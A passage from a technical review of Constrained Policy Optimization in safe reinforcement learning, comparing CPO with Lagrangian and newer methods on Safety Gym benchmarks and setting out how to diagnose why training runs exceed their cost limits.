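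The tested program departs further from the theory. It uses the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which splits the problem into parts and updates the policy, the excess and a multiplier in turn. It updates the policy with the clipped objective of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a first-order method that removes the incentive to move importance ratios far from 1, and stops when the KL divergence passes a threshold. The proof does not cover this program, and nobody knows how large σ would have to be on the test tasks even for the idealized version.

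The tests used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. In four tasks, a point robot or a car had to circle an area or reach goals. In the other four, simulated walkers and swimmers had to move without exceeding a speed limit.

| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | FCPO reward | FCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 87.0 | 15.0 | 96.2 | 13.7 |
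| Car, circle | 37.3 | 64.7 | 38.7 | 16.1 |
| Point, goal | 20.0 | 26.5 | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| Car, goal | 22.5 | 30.3 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 3,031 | 14.3 | 3,336 | 17.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,844 | 21.0 | 3,053 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5 | 26.7 | 147.4 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 | 0.2 | 6,620 | 5.9 |

FCPO earned the highest reward of the five methods on every task and met the cost limit on six. On the two goal tasks, it exceeded the limit and had the highest cost of the five. P3O, an earlier method with the same kind of penalty but without ADMM, earned almost no reward on those two tasks, so the penalty alone does not explain FCPO's results.

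These figures are weaker evidence than the training curves, which cover five runs per method. For the table, Sun and colleagues trained with one random seed and varied only the evaluation seeds, so the results do not reflect differences between training runs. They also removed the randomness from the agents' actions, which roughly doubled FCPO's reward on the point robot's circle task, from about 47 to 96. The policy they evaluated therefore behaved very differently from the one they had trained under the limit. CPO's results for the car's circle task, including the standard deviations, match P3O's to the second decimal place, probably because of a copying error.

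Sun and colleagues also varied σ from 5 to 40 and found little effect on reward or cost. On the car's goal task, the cost stayed between 29.3 and 29.9. If a weak penalty were the cause, a stronger one should have lowered the cost, so errors in the cost estimates or in the approximate solver are more likely explanations. Sun and colleagues blame sparse rewards and randomly placed obstacles for the poor results on the goal tasks.

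FCPO was developed largely to deal with infeasible policies, but final rewards and costs do not measure how well it does so. A direct test would be to start FCPO and CPO from the same infeasible policies, then count the updates each needs to get under the cost limit and measure the reward each loses on the way.

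## Whether the cost limit held in experiments

CPO kept costs close to their limits in the experiments that introduced it. Two years later it exceeded the limit on almost every task of a harder benchmark, while Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within it. More recent comparisons fall between these two results.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on the five circle and gather tasks described earlier, with the point robot, the ant and the humanoid. Each policy network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. They repeated every experiment with different random seeds, 5 for the point robot and 10 for the others. Some of the limits were strict. In the point robot's gather task, each run starts with two apples and eight bombs, and the limit of 0.1 lets the robot touch about one bomb in every ten runs.

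The experiments compared CPO with the Lagrangian method described earlier, using the same batch sizes and line search for both. The Lagrangian multiplier started at zero, and its learning rate of 0.01 was the better of two tried. The experiments also included TRPO, which maximizes reward without regard to cost. Its policies broke the limits, so maximizing reward alone was not enough to meet them.

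CPO soon brought the cost to its limit and held it there, almost exactly for the point robot. The Lagrangian method usually ended with a feasible policy, but its cost was often too high or too low during training. For the ant, it spiked around iteration 350. CPO's tighter control of the cost did not generally reduce its returns.

Most of these curves show the shaped cost, which includes the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state. Only the point robot's gather task had no shaping. Shaping can only add to the cost, so a policy at the limit on the shaped cost is at or below it on the true cost. The curves are therefore a conservative test of whether CPO met the limit. But they may exaggerate the Lagrangian method's violations, because a spike in the shaped cost does not prove that the true cost exceeded the limit.

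### The Safety Gym benchmark

Ray and colleagues built 18 constrained tasks by combining three robots, three jobs and two obstacle densities. The robots were a point robot, a car with two driven wheels, and Doggo, a four-legged robot with twelve controls. They had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars or moving objects. The layout changed at the start of every episode, so an agent could not memorize a safe path. The cost limit allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

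The networks were larger than those used in 2017, with two layers of 256 units. CPO had no cost shaping, and the Lagrangian methods combined an adjustable multiplier with either TRPO or PPO. Each method trained with three seeds per task, for 10 million steps on the simpler robots and 100 million on Doggo.

Ray and colleagues measured three things and divided each by the result of unconstrained PPO on the same task, so that PPO always scores 1:

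- The return is the average reward per episode at the end of training.
- The violation is the average cost per episode above the limit at the end of training, or zero if the policy meets the limit. If PPO has a cost of 125 and another agent has 85, that agent's violation is 60/100 = 0.6.
- The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. Before the division by PPO's result, a rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit.

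The averages over all 18 tasks were:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO was far over the cost limit at the end of training, and it incurred more than twice as much cost during training as either Lagrangian method. It earned more reward, but these tasks trade reward against cost, so part of that reward came from unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO's higher reward could not raise it above any agent that met the limit. The experiment does not show how much reward CPO would have earned within the limit.

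The results differ a great deal between robots:

| Robot | TRPO return | TRPO violation | CPO return | CPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.436 | 0.975 | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 1.158 | 0.909 | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.688 | 1.513 | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

Doggo accounts for about 60% of CPO's total violation. CPO scored 1.065 on Doggo, which means it exceeded the limit by more than PPO, which had no constraint. TRPO is a fairer reference because CPO is built on it. TRPO scored 1.513 on Doggo, so the constraint removed about 30% of the violation there, compared with about 60% on the point robot and the car.

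TRPO-Lagrangian kept the Doggo robot's cost down but achieved only 5% of PPO's return, and PPO-Lagrangian achieved none. A robot that hardly moves can meet the limit easily, so the Doggo results are weak evidence that Lagrangian methods can learn a task safely. The point robot results are better evidence, because TRPO-Lagrangian achieved more than half of PPO's return with almost no violation.

### Weighing the contradiction

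Ray and colleagues acknowledged that their findings contradicted the 2017 result. Bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation, because Achiam led the work on CPO and was also one of the benchmark's two lead authors.

In both the 2017 and 2019 studies, Lagrangian methods usually reached a feasible policy by the end of training. The main difference was that CPO violated its limits in 2019. Ray and colleagues attributed these violations to approximation errors and inferred that their tasks were harder than any on which CPO had been tested. This is plausible because the ant's corridor was in the same place in every run, whereas Safety Gym's obstacles moved between episodes. The lack of cost shaping probably contributed too, although CPO had come close to its limits without shaping in 2017.

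Tuning may also have affected both comparisons. The 2017 comparison included only two rates for the Lagrangian method and otherwise used the same settings for it as for CPO. In 2019 Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that the results might not be the best each could achieve. A better-tuned CPO might have had smaller violations.

Three seeds are too few to rank methods on a single task, but across 18 tasks they give 54 training runs per method, and CPO failed to fully meet the limit on nearly every task. The difference between 0.593 and 0.018 is too large to be explained by chance.

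In a 2021 thesis, Achiam wrote that the benchmark had exposed CPO's limits and prompted a change of direction. The new direction was a Lagrangian method with *PID control*, a technique that engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed at a set value. With e for the latest excess of cost over the limit, it sets the multiplier to

ν = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (running sum of e) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)).

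An ordinary Lagrangian method uses the running sum. The term K_P · e makes the multiplier respond immediately to the current excess, and the last term responds to rising cost before the policy reaches its limit. Achiam found that adding these two terms made training markedly more stable.

### Comparisons since 2024

Belouadah and colleagues included CPO among eleven rivals to their own method, CSPO. They used nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million training steps. The robots either had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit or had to reach goals and press buttons among obstacles. These are the results for seven of the tasks, averaged over the last fifth of training:

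| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost | CSPO return | CSPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,056 | 19.6 | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,213 | 18.3 | 6,415 | 25.5 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,639 | 28.1 | 607 | 22.6 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| Point, goal | 22.6 | 26.9 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Car, goal | 26.7 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
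| Point, button | 7.0 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| Car, button | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.52 | 25.8 | 0.70 | 23.4 |

CPO's cost was well under the limit for the ant and the humanoid, with returns about 5% below the best in the table. Its cost exceeded the limit by 2 to 3 on three tasks and by 8 on the car's button task. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on three tasks, but never by more than 2. CPO's results in the FCPO tests described earlier had a similar pattern.

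The comparison between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is probably more reliable than CSPO's lead, because CSPO's developers ran the tests and chose its correction strength separately for the two kinds of task. All the methods ran in OmniSafe, whose version of CPO has mismatched units, so CPO's costs in the table reflect that version more than the update Achiam and colleagues derived.

CPO did better in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024), a smaller study that trained five methods on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, again with a limit of 25 but with only three seeds. In the point robot's circle task, CPO had a final cost of 13.2 and was the only method to meet the limit. The other four had costs between 75 and 182. On the hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both met the cost limit, with costs of 18.7 and 15.1,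 but CPO earned a reward of only 531, compared with 868 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

On the goal task, CPO's final cost was 42.6 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 27.1. Both had negative returns, so neither had learned the task. They were trained on batches of only ten episodes, half as many as Belouadah and colleagues used when they got a return of 22.6 from CPO on the same task.

In these experiments, CPO kept within the cost limit more reliably when the cost depended on a fixed boundary or the robot's own speed, as in the circle task or the ant's speed limit. It had more trouble with obstacles whose positions changed between episodes. The hopper fits this pattern less well, because CPO met the hopper's cost limit in one study and exceeded it in the other.

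### The settings of Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods look more reliable than CPO in most of these comparisons, but their results depend heavily on settings that CPO does not have. Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's starting value and learning rate in PPO-Lagrangian. A high starting value often led to overly cautious policies, and a low one could cause long violations of the cost limit or swings in cost. CSPO was less sensitive to both settings.

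Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of such settings in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary update and with PID control. They did not test CPO. Each task had two cost limits, and each setting had ten seeds, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

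No rule was best in every case, and the ranking could change with the limit. On the point robot's button task with a limit of 10, the ordinary update had an average cost of 7.8 and PID control had 15.6. With a limit of 25, the ordinary update averaged 26.7, slightly over the limit, and PID control averaged 24.9, just under it. Over all 16 combinations of task and limit, the ordinary update's average cost exceeded the limit in four, by at most 11%. PID control's exceeded it in seven, and in one of these it was almost three times the limit. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with K_D at zero, so these results do not refute Achiam's finding.

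Even a fixed multiplier chosen for the given limit was unreliable. The point robot's cost on the circle task was 4.8, well below the limit of 25. The ant's return averaged −2,602 (standard deviation 6,697 across seeds), compared with 3,387 under the ordinary update.

Results can differ as much between studies as between methods. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 607 on the hopper in the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, and 1,683 in those by Spoor and colleagues. Both studies used a cost limit of 25 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, and PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in both. But Spoor and colleagues started with a much higher multiplier, trained a larger network for three and a half times as long, and rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. CPO's apparent advantage of about 1,000 on this task may therefore reflect the settings used for PPO-Lagrangian.

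Spoor and colleagues also plotted the best return against the cost. In the circle task, return falls steeply as the cost drops below about 20 but hardly rises as the cost increases beyond that, so a limit of 10 is a much harder test than a limit of 50. They recommend testing each task at several limits. The comparisons with CPO described here used only one limit per task, so we can learn little from them about how CPO's violations depend on the limit.

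### Judging a reported result

A policy can finish training under the cost limit after violating it many times. In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian ended the point robot's goal task with an average cost of 22.0, which was under the limit. During training, they counted about 112 violations per run, and the cost took an average of 7.1 batches, or about 140 episodes, to return to the limit. The count must refer to batches over the limit, because 112 separate violations of that length would not fit into a run of 500 batches. For CSPO, they counted 66 violations, with an average recovery time of 3.1 batches. Their table of recovery times leaves out CPO, although CPO was mainly meant to stay near the limit throughout training.

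The number of violations can mislead as well. If a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit, about half of its batches will exceed the limit from sampling noise alone. A method that follows the limit closely, as CPO is meant to, will therefore record many small violations, so experiments need to report the size of violations along with their number.

The cost rate used by Ray and colleagues covers all of training but doesn't show how the cost was spread over it. A run in which every episode costs 25 has the same cost rate as one in which episode costs alternate between 0 and 50. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but preferred the cost rate to a sum of the amounts by which episodes exceeded the limit, because they thought equal total costs usually mean equal risk.

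Averages over seeds can hide unsafe runs. In the circle task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues measured an average cost of 19.9 for the ordinary multiplier update, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, about one run in four would exceed the limit. Ray and colleagues avoided part of this problem by calculating each run's excess over the limit before averaging. Two runs with costs of 5 and 45 have an average cost of 25, which meets the limit, but their average excess is 10. Belouadah and colleagues instead reported the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes comparisons of returns less sensitive to outliers, but it also removes the highest costs, which matter most for safety.

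The results also depend on the number of test episodes, and Eckel and colleagues evaluated each trained policy on only ten. On the goal task, CPO's cost averaged 42.6 over all ten episodes and 85.2 over the worst five. The second figure is exactly twice the first, so the other five must have had zero cost. During training, CPO's cost rate was only 0.01, or 10 per 1,000 steps. A few bad test episodes may therefore explain much of its apparent failure.

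Eckel and colleagues argue that the length of a violation also matters, since a robot that stays in a danger zone for eight consecutive steps is at greater risk than one that briefly crosses its edge eight times. For each episode, they divide the longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch, then average the worst tenth of batches in each third of training. On this measure, CPO was safer than TRPO-Lagrangian in every third of training on all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the circle task, CPO's score fell from 0.57 to 0.29, while TRPO-Lagrangian's fell from 0.83 to 0.58.

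However, a low score does not prove that a method is safe. In the paper's own simpler circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take the shortest route, straight through the forbidden area. Its score late in training was lower than CPO's, but its final cost was 9 against a limit of 5. The measure also favours methods that collect one episode at a time, because the highest value among ten episodes tends to be larger than the value of a single one.

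CPO and PPO-Lagrangian differ in both their treatment of cost and their underlying learning algorithm, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by building CPO and the methods it is compared with on TRPO, with the same network sizes and training procedure. Safety Gym also allows a comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian, whose violation was 0.018 against CPO's 0.593. A difference between TRPO and PPO cannot explain that gap.

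## Finding out why a run exceeds its cost limit

Benchmark scores show how far CPO exceeds its cost limit but not why. Zhang and colleagues named sampling noise, Taylor approximations and conjugate gradient as sources of error, but did not measure the error from each. They reported that their own algorithm, FOCOPS, which avoids the Taylor approximations and conjugate gradient, outperformed CPO. But FOCOPS also keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν gradually, as a Lagrangian method does, so the comparison does not show how much the approximations hurt CPO.

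The shift in visited states is a fourth source of error, and bias in the cost critic is a fifth. Measuring the five errors separately is useful because each needs a different correction.

### Four estimates of one policy's cost

Comparing four estimates of the new policy's cost after a single update distinguishes most of these errors from one another. The values below come from the two-decision task, with both risky probabilities raised from 0.1 to about 0.142.

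| Estimate of the new policy's cost | Data | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction, current cost plus bᵀx | Training batch | 1.71 |
| Surrogate cost | Training batch | 1.83 |
| Surrogate cost, with observed costs instead of the critic | Large new batch from the old policy | 1.83 |
| Average cost | Large batch from the new policy | 2.01 |

Curvature causes the gap between the first two values, and the shift in visited states causes the gap between the last two. The two surrogate values match only because the example uses exact probabilities. In a real run, sampling noise and critic error would make them differ.

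The linearization test needs no new data. CPO's line search already calculates the surrogate cost and KL divergence of each trial step, so a program only has to log them next to the linear and quadratic predictions. The search also rejects steps whose surrogate cost is too high, so linearization is an unlikely cause of a persistent violation if the cost check works.

Isolating the shift in visited states takes two large batches, one from each policy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison for reward. It plotted the surrogate and the true reward along TRPO's update on a simulated humanoid, with the true reward at each point estimated from a million recorded steps. Early in training, the two curves roughly agreed. Later, when TRPO calculated its update from an ordinary batch of 2,048 steps, they often disagreed, and moving in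 a direction that raised the surrogate could lower the true reward. With far larger batches, the surrogate matched the true reward much more closely.

A larger batch does not reduce the shift in visited states, so most of the disagreement probably came from noise. The humanoid's trust-region radius was 0.07, seven times CPO's, so the shift is less likely to be the main problem at CPO's radius. This evidence does not fully apply to cost. A humanoid earns reward at almost every step, whereas a robot may incur cost only when it hits something, and a small change of course can determine whether it does.

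### Noise in the measured cost

Suppose four episodes in five cost 5 and the fifth costs 105. The average is 25, which equals the limit, and the standard deviation is 40. The average over 30 episodes has a standard error of 40/√30, or 7.3.

A typical batch contains six of the expensive episodes, but about a quarter of batches contain four or fewer. With four, the measured cost is 18.3, so CPO calculates a margin of 6.7 that does not exist. If the trust region allows it, CPO then chooses a policy with a predicted cost of 25. The true cost of that policy will be 31.7, even if the rest of the calculation is exact.

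Running another 1,000 episodes with the policy fixed isolates this error and reduces the standard error to 1.3. The number of episodes matters more than the number of steps, because the 2,048-step batches that Ilyas and colleagues used would hold only two episodes of 1,000 steps.

Rare disasters are harder to detect. If 2% of episodes cost 1,000 and the others cost 5, the average is again about 25. But 55% of batches of 30 episodes contain no disaster, so the measured cost is 5 and CPO calculates a margin of 20. The estimate is therefore too low in most batches, even though it is correct on average.

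### Why symmetric noise raises the cost

Noise in the cost gradient b can raise the true cost even if the gradient is correct on average, because CPO uses the noisy gradient to choose its step and so tends to choose directions in which the batch underestimates the cost.

We can see this by adding a third parameter, which affects neither reward nor cost, to the earlier example. Let H be the identity matrix, δ = 0.5, g = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), with the policy exactly at its cost limit. Suppose noise adds either +2 or −2 to the third component of b, with equal probability.

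If the noise is +2, lowering the third parameter appears, from the batch, to lower the cost. CPO's step is about (0.93, −0.10, −0.34), with a predicted cost change of zero, but the true cost rises by 0.69, nearly as much as the 0.8 from a TRPO step that ignores cost. If the noise is −2, CPO raises the third parameter instead and the true cost again rises by 0.69, so the two errors do not cancel.

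The size of the noise falls with the square root of the batch size:

| Batch size | Size of the noise | Predicted change in cost | True change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2 | 0 | +0.69 |
| 4× | 1 | 0 | +0.49 |
| 16× | 0.5 | 0 | +0.23 |
| 64× | 0.25 | 0 | +0.07 |

Quadrupling the batch size reduces the error only a little at first. Once the noise is small compared with the true gradient, each further quadrupling removes up to three quarters of the remaining error.

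The line search cannot detect this error because it reuses the training batch. Computing the surrogate cost on a second batch from the old policy can reveal it. The noise in that batch is independent of the step, so the estimated rise equals the true rise of 0.69 on average.

Experiments confirm that gradient estimates can be poor. Ilyas and colleagues compared TRPO's and PPO's reward gradients from ordinary batches with a reference gradient from ten million steps. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was low and sometimes zero or negative, even while the agents kept improving. The estimates were worse on harder tasks and later in training. CPO's gradients should be better because its batches of 30,000 to 100,000 steps are 15 to 50 times larger, but its cost gradients need to be tested separately.

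### Bias in the critic

A larger batch reduces noise but not bias. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) approximates the expected cosine between an estimated gradient and the true one by

m/√(1 + v/B),

where B is the batch size and v measures the noise. The number m is the cosine that remains with unlimited data, and it is below 1 if bias turns the estimate away from the true direction.

Suppose observed costs alone give m = 1 and v = 40,000 steps, while a critic reduces v to 10,000 but lowers m to 0.8. The critic gives a higher cosine with a batch of 20,000 steps (0.65 against 0.58), but a lower one with 100,000 steps (0.76 against 0.85). Because CPO multiplies its gradients by H⁻¹, the cosine measures how well an estimator recovers the gradient, but not how good the resulting step is.

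A critic that underestimates dangerous states more than safe ones is harmful, but bias that is the same in every state does little damage. If the critic's predictions are all too low by 10, the estimated advantages of all actions in a continuing run shift by the same amount, so the average gradient does not change.

In the two-decision task, state 2 has an expected cost of 10. If the critic predicts 4 and the GAE parameter β is 0, the estimated difference in cost between the first risky action and the safe one is 3.96 instead of 9.9. An update that used its whole cost margin to raise the probability of the first risky action would then raise it 2.5 times as much as it should. With β = 1, the critic's error would cancel on average.

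An identity that Achiam and colleagues proved allows a quick check:

J_C(π) = E[V_C(s₀)] + 1/(1 − γ) · E[C + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s)].

The last expectation is the critic's average one-step error, with early steps weighted more heavily. If it is 0.02 and γ is 0.99, the critic underestimates the cost from the starting states by 2 on average. This check uses only the existing batch, but a critic can pass it even if its estimates are too low in dangerous states and too high in safe ones. A more thorough test is to restart a simulator many times from selected states and average the observed costs.

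A critic's training error can't replace such tests. Ilyas and colleagues examined value networks trained on a simulated two-legged walker. The networks fitted their training targets well, even on new data, but those targets depended partly on the networks' own earlier predictions, and the networks were off by about 50% from the true values. Even so, agents trained without a value network earned almost ten times less reward.

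Better critics can improve the gradient. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, periodically made randomly altered copies of the critic and kept whichever had the lowest error on recorded data. On the hopper task, this brought PPO's critic closer to the observed returns of 1,000 complete episodes. The average cosine similarity between repeated gradient estimates rose by about 0.1, and returns over five tasks rose by 26% on average. This cosine compares the estimates with one another, so it measures noise and would not reveal a bias they all share.

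Too little critic training is a simpler problem. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) traces a complete failure of PPO on the Hopper task to training on the whole batch at once instead of in minibatches, which gave the critic too few gradient steps. A test with a larger batch should therefore control for the amount of critic training. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that the values the critic has to predict also change with every policy update.

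A critic is easier to test precisely with a language model, because a program can restart the model from any point in a text. *VinePPO* (2024) averaged the results of 256 continuations to get a reference value for each reasoning step. PPO's critic came within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time. For most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

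*Privy to the Foil* (2026) also used 256 continuations per state. PPO's critic ranked pairs of states correctly 78% of the time at the end of the text, but the changes in its predictions from step to step had almost no correlation with the true changes. This is a serious weakness because advantage estimates depend on those changes. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training targets. Every state in an answer shares the same final reward, so the critic learns to give those states similar values. All these experiments measured reward, but robots usually incur costs at particular steps, which should make this flattening less severe for their cost critics.

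### Underestimated cost and the MICE method

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), Gao, Ding and colleagues compared the cost critic's predictions at intervals during training with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. With both CPO and PID control, the predictions were consistently too low across several tasks.

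A run can exceed its cost limit because the lowest of several noisy cost predictions tends to be too low. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's error for each is independently +2 or −2 with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. Q-learning methods that train on the lowest predicted cost feed this underestimate back into the critic.

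CPO's critic predicts the average cost under the current policy rather than a minimum, so Gao and colleagues adapt a different argument from TD3, a method that trains two critics. They argue that an update to lower the predicted cost moves the policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Their result covers small deterministic policy-gradient steps and assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of the policy that exact values would have produced. CPO, however, uses stochastic policies. It also retrains the critic on new data after every update, which should correct some of the bias. The critic would also predict costs that are too low if it lagged behind while the agent learned a faster and more dangerous behaviour.

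Their remedy, MICE, adds an artificial cost near places where the agent recently got into trouble. The program stores the unsafe states from the previous policy's batch, after a random projection that reduces the number of dimensions. For a new state s, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates the *intrinsic cost*

c_I(s) = √(Σ K(s, sᵢ)), where K(s, sᵢ) = 0.001/(l² + 0.001)

and l is the distance between the projected states. Before rescaling, a state identical to all ten neighbours gets an intrinsic cost of 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each neighbour, the figure is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1.

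The critic then trains on the target

C + η · c_I(s) + γQ_C(s′, a′),

in which the weight η changes with the critic's measured bias:

ηₙ₊₁ = max(0, γⁿ · (ηₙ − ρΔₙ/c_I)).

Here ρ is the critic's learning rate, n counts updates, and Δₙ is the predicted cost minus the discounted cost observed in sampled episodes. If the prediction is too low, Δₙ is negative and tends to raise η. The factor γⁿ shrinks the correction with each update. At γ = 0.99 the factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so MICE can hardly correct a bias that appears late in training.

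The fading is necessary for the convergence proof. Gao and colleagues prove that the critic reaches the correct values if it stores a separate value for every state and action, visits each pair infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. The proof does not cover neural networks. Their bound on the cost of the next policy is

J_C(π′) ≤ d − I + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the expected discounted total of η · c_I under the new policy. This is CPO's worst-case bound with the limit lowered by I, and it is still too loose to be informative at their settings.

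The proof also has a gap because the constraint averages the intrinsic cost over states from the current policy, while the quantity I averages it over states from the new one. If the new policy spends more time near danger, I is larger than the margin the constraint leaves.

In this constraint, the intrinsic cost depends on the state but not on the action. Adding it to the one-step advantage therefore raises the predicted cost of every action in a state equally, which has the same effect as lowering the limit. The intrinsic cost can steer the agent away from danger only through the costs of the later states an action leads to. The program includes those later costs because it estimates advantages with GAE.

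Gao and colleagues tested MICE with both CPO and PID control on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. In the reported curves, MICE reduced violations and kept returns similar to or better than those of the other methods. On the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. On the car's goal task, CPO exceeded the limit, and adding MICE improved its compliance. MICE also adapted to limits of 0 and 15 on the point robot's goal task.

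The critic's measured bias approached zero with MICE, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because MICE adjusts η to match predictions to observed costs. The comparison with a TD3-style method, which used the higher prediction of two cost critics, is more informative. That method reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and MICE controlled costs better. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered returns, and 5 led to more violations than 3. Where the cost is added therefore seems to matter.

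These experiments show that the cost critics were biased and that MICE reduced violations. MICE also adds a safety margin, so the experiments don't show how many violations the bias caused. A cleaner test would run CPO without the intrinsic cost, using an accurate critic trained on many extra episodes.

The CPO solution in Gao and colleagues' appendix repeats both errors in the published formulas. It gives ν the wrong sign and uses a dual problem for a smaller trust region. If their program follows the appendix, part of CPO's excess cost could come from the solver.

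A method's guarantee can also depend on the critic. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) mixes the agent's policy with the action that is safest according to a critic whenever the planned actions would exceed a cost budget. Its bound on expected cost depends only on how accurately that critic predicts the lowest achievable cost. The size of the trust region therefore doesn't affect the bound, but critic errors matter even more.

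### Conjugate gradient and damping

Ten rounds of conjugate gradient and a damping of 0.1 give only approximate values of H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. Call the approximations u_g and u_b. They need not cause a cost violation. If the program calculates r = bᵀu_g and s = bᵀu_b, then a step that meets the limit exactly has

bᵀx = (r − νs)/λ = −c.

The predicted cost is therefore correct even if u_g and u_b contain errors, but those errors may make the step gain less reward or have the wrong length.

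Damping can still affect costs indirectly, because it lowers s and therefore √(2δs), CPO's estimate of the largest possible correction. If H is 0.25, as in the one-parameter example, a damping of 0.1 lowers this estimate by 15%, so CPO switches to recovery earlier than it should.

Two checks separate conjugate gradient error from damping error without new data. With an exact inverse, damped or not, bᵀu_g equals gᵀu_b, so a difference shows that conjugate gradient stopped too early. Recalculating the step from the same batch with less damping and more iterations shows how much damping changes the predicted reward and the actual KL divergence.

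### A procedure for diagnosis

The first step, before testing the estimates, is to check that c and b use the same units, because the mismatch in FSRL and OmniSafe makes the predicted changes meaningless. The next step is to run the final policy for about 1,000 new episodes, with the same randomness in its actions as during training. If the average cost is at or below the limit, the apparent violation was noise in the training batch.

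If the violation is real, it helps to record the predicted and measured change in cost at every update. A single comparison is very noisy. If each batch's cost estimate has a standard error of 7.3, the difference between two batches has a standard error of 10.3. But when the measured changes are added up, the costs of all batches except the first and last cancel, so over 100 updates the average measured change has a standard error of only about 0.1.

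Suppose the cost stays level at 32 while each update is predicted to lower it by 7. The predictions then overestimate the reduction by an average of 7 per update. If the predictions are accurate and the cost is still too high, each update may be able to correct only a small part of the excess, or recovery may have stalled at a policy from which no small change lowers the cost.

When the predictions are wrong, you can find out why by saving one policy from the run and measuring the true cost a quarter of the way, halfway and all the way through its next step. Ilyas and colleagues used this method for reward. If the true cost departs from the prediction in proportion to the distance moved, the estimated gradient is wrong. If it starts in the predicted direction and then curves upward, the step is too long for the approximations.

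Repeating the update from the saved policy with different settings narrows down the cause. Each setting needs several independent batches, because one update can succeed or fail by chance. If one error dominates, its effect on the new policy's cost should change roughly like this:

| Error | Radius δ cut to a quarter | Batch four times as large | Observed costs instead of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
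| Shift in visited states, linearization | Falls to a quarter | No change | No change |
| Noise in the measured cost gap | No change in the measurement | Falls by half | No change |
| Noise in the cost gradient | Falls by half | Falls by up to three quarters | Usually rises |
| Bias in the critic | Falls by half | Little change | Disappears |

The test with observed costs sets β_C = 1 and needs a large batch, because at ordinary batch sizes the extra noise can hide the improvement. If this test fixes the problem, the next step is to repeat it with the critic at the same batch size. The critic is the likely cause if the violation returns; otherwise, the larger batch was enough to fix it.

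How large the batch must be depends on the task. *GradAlign* (2026) repeated its estimates of the similarity between language-model gradients with different random seeds. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.30 with 32 samples per problem and 0.79 with 512. The same check works for CPO, where one can calculate b from two independent batches and enlarge both until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction.

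### When the average meets the limit

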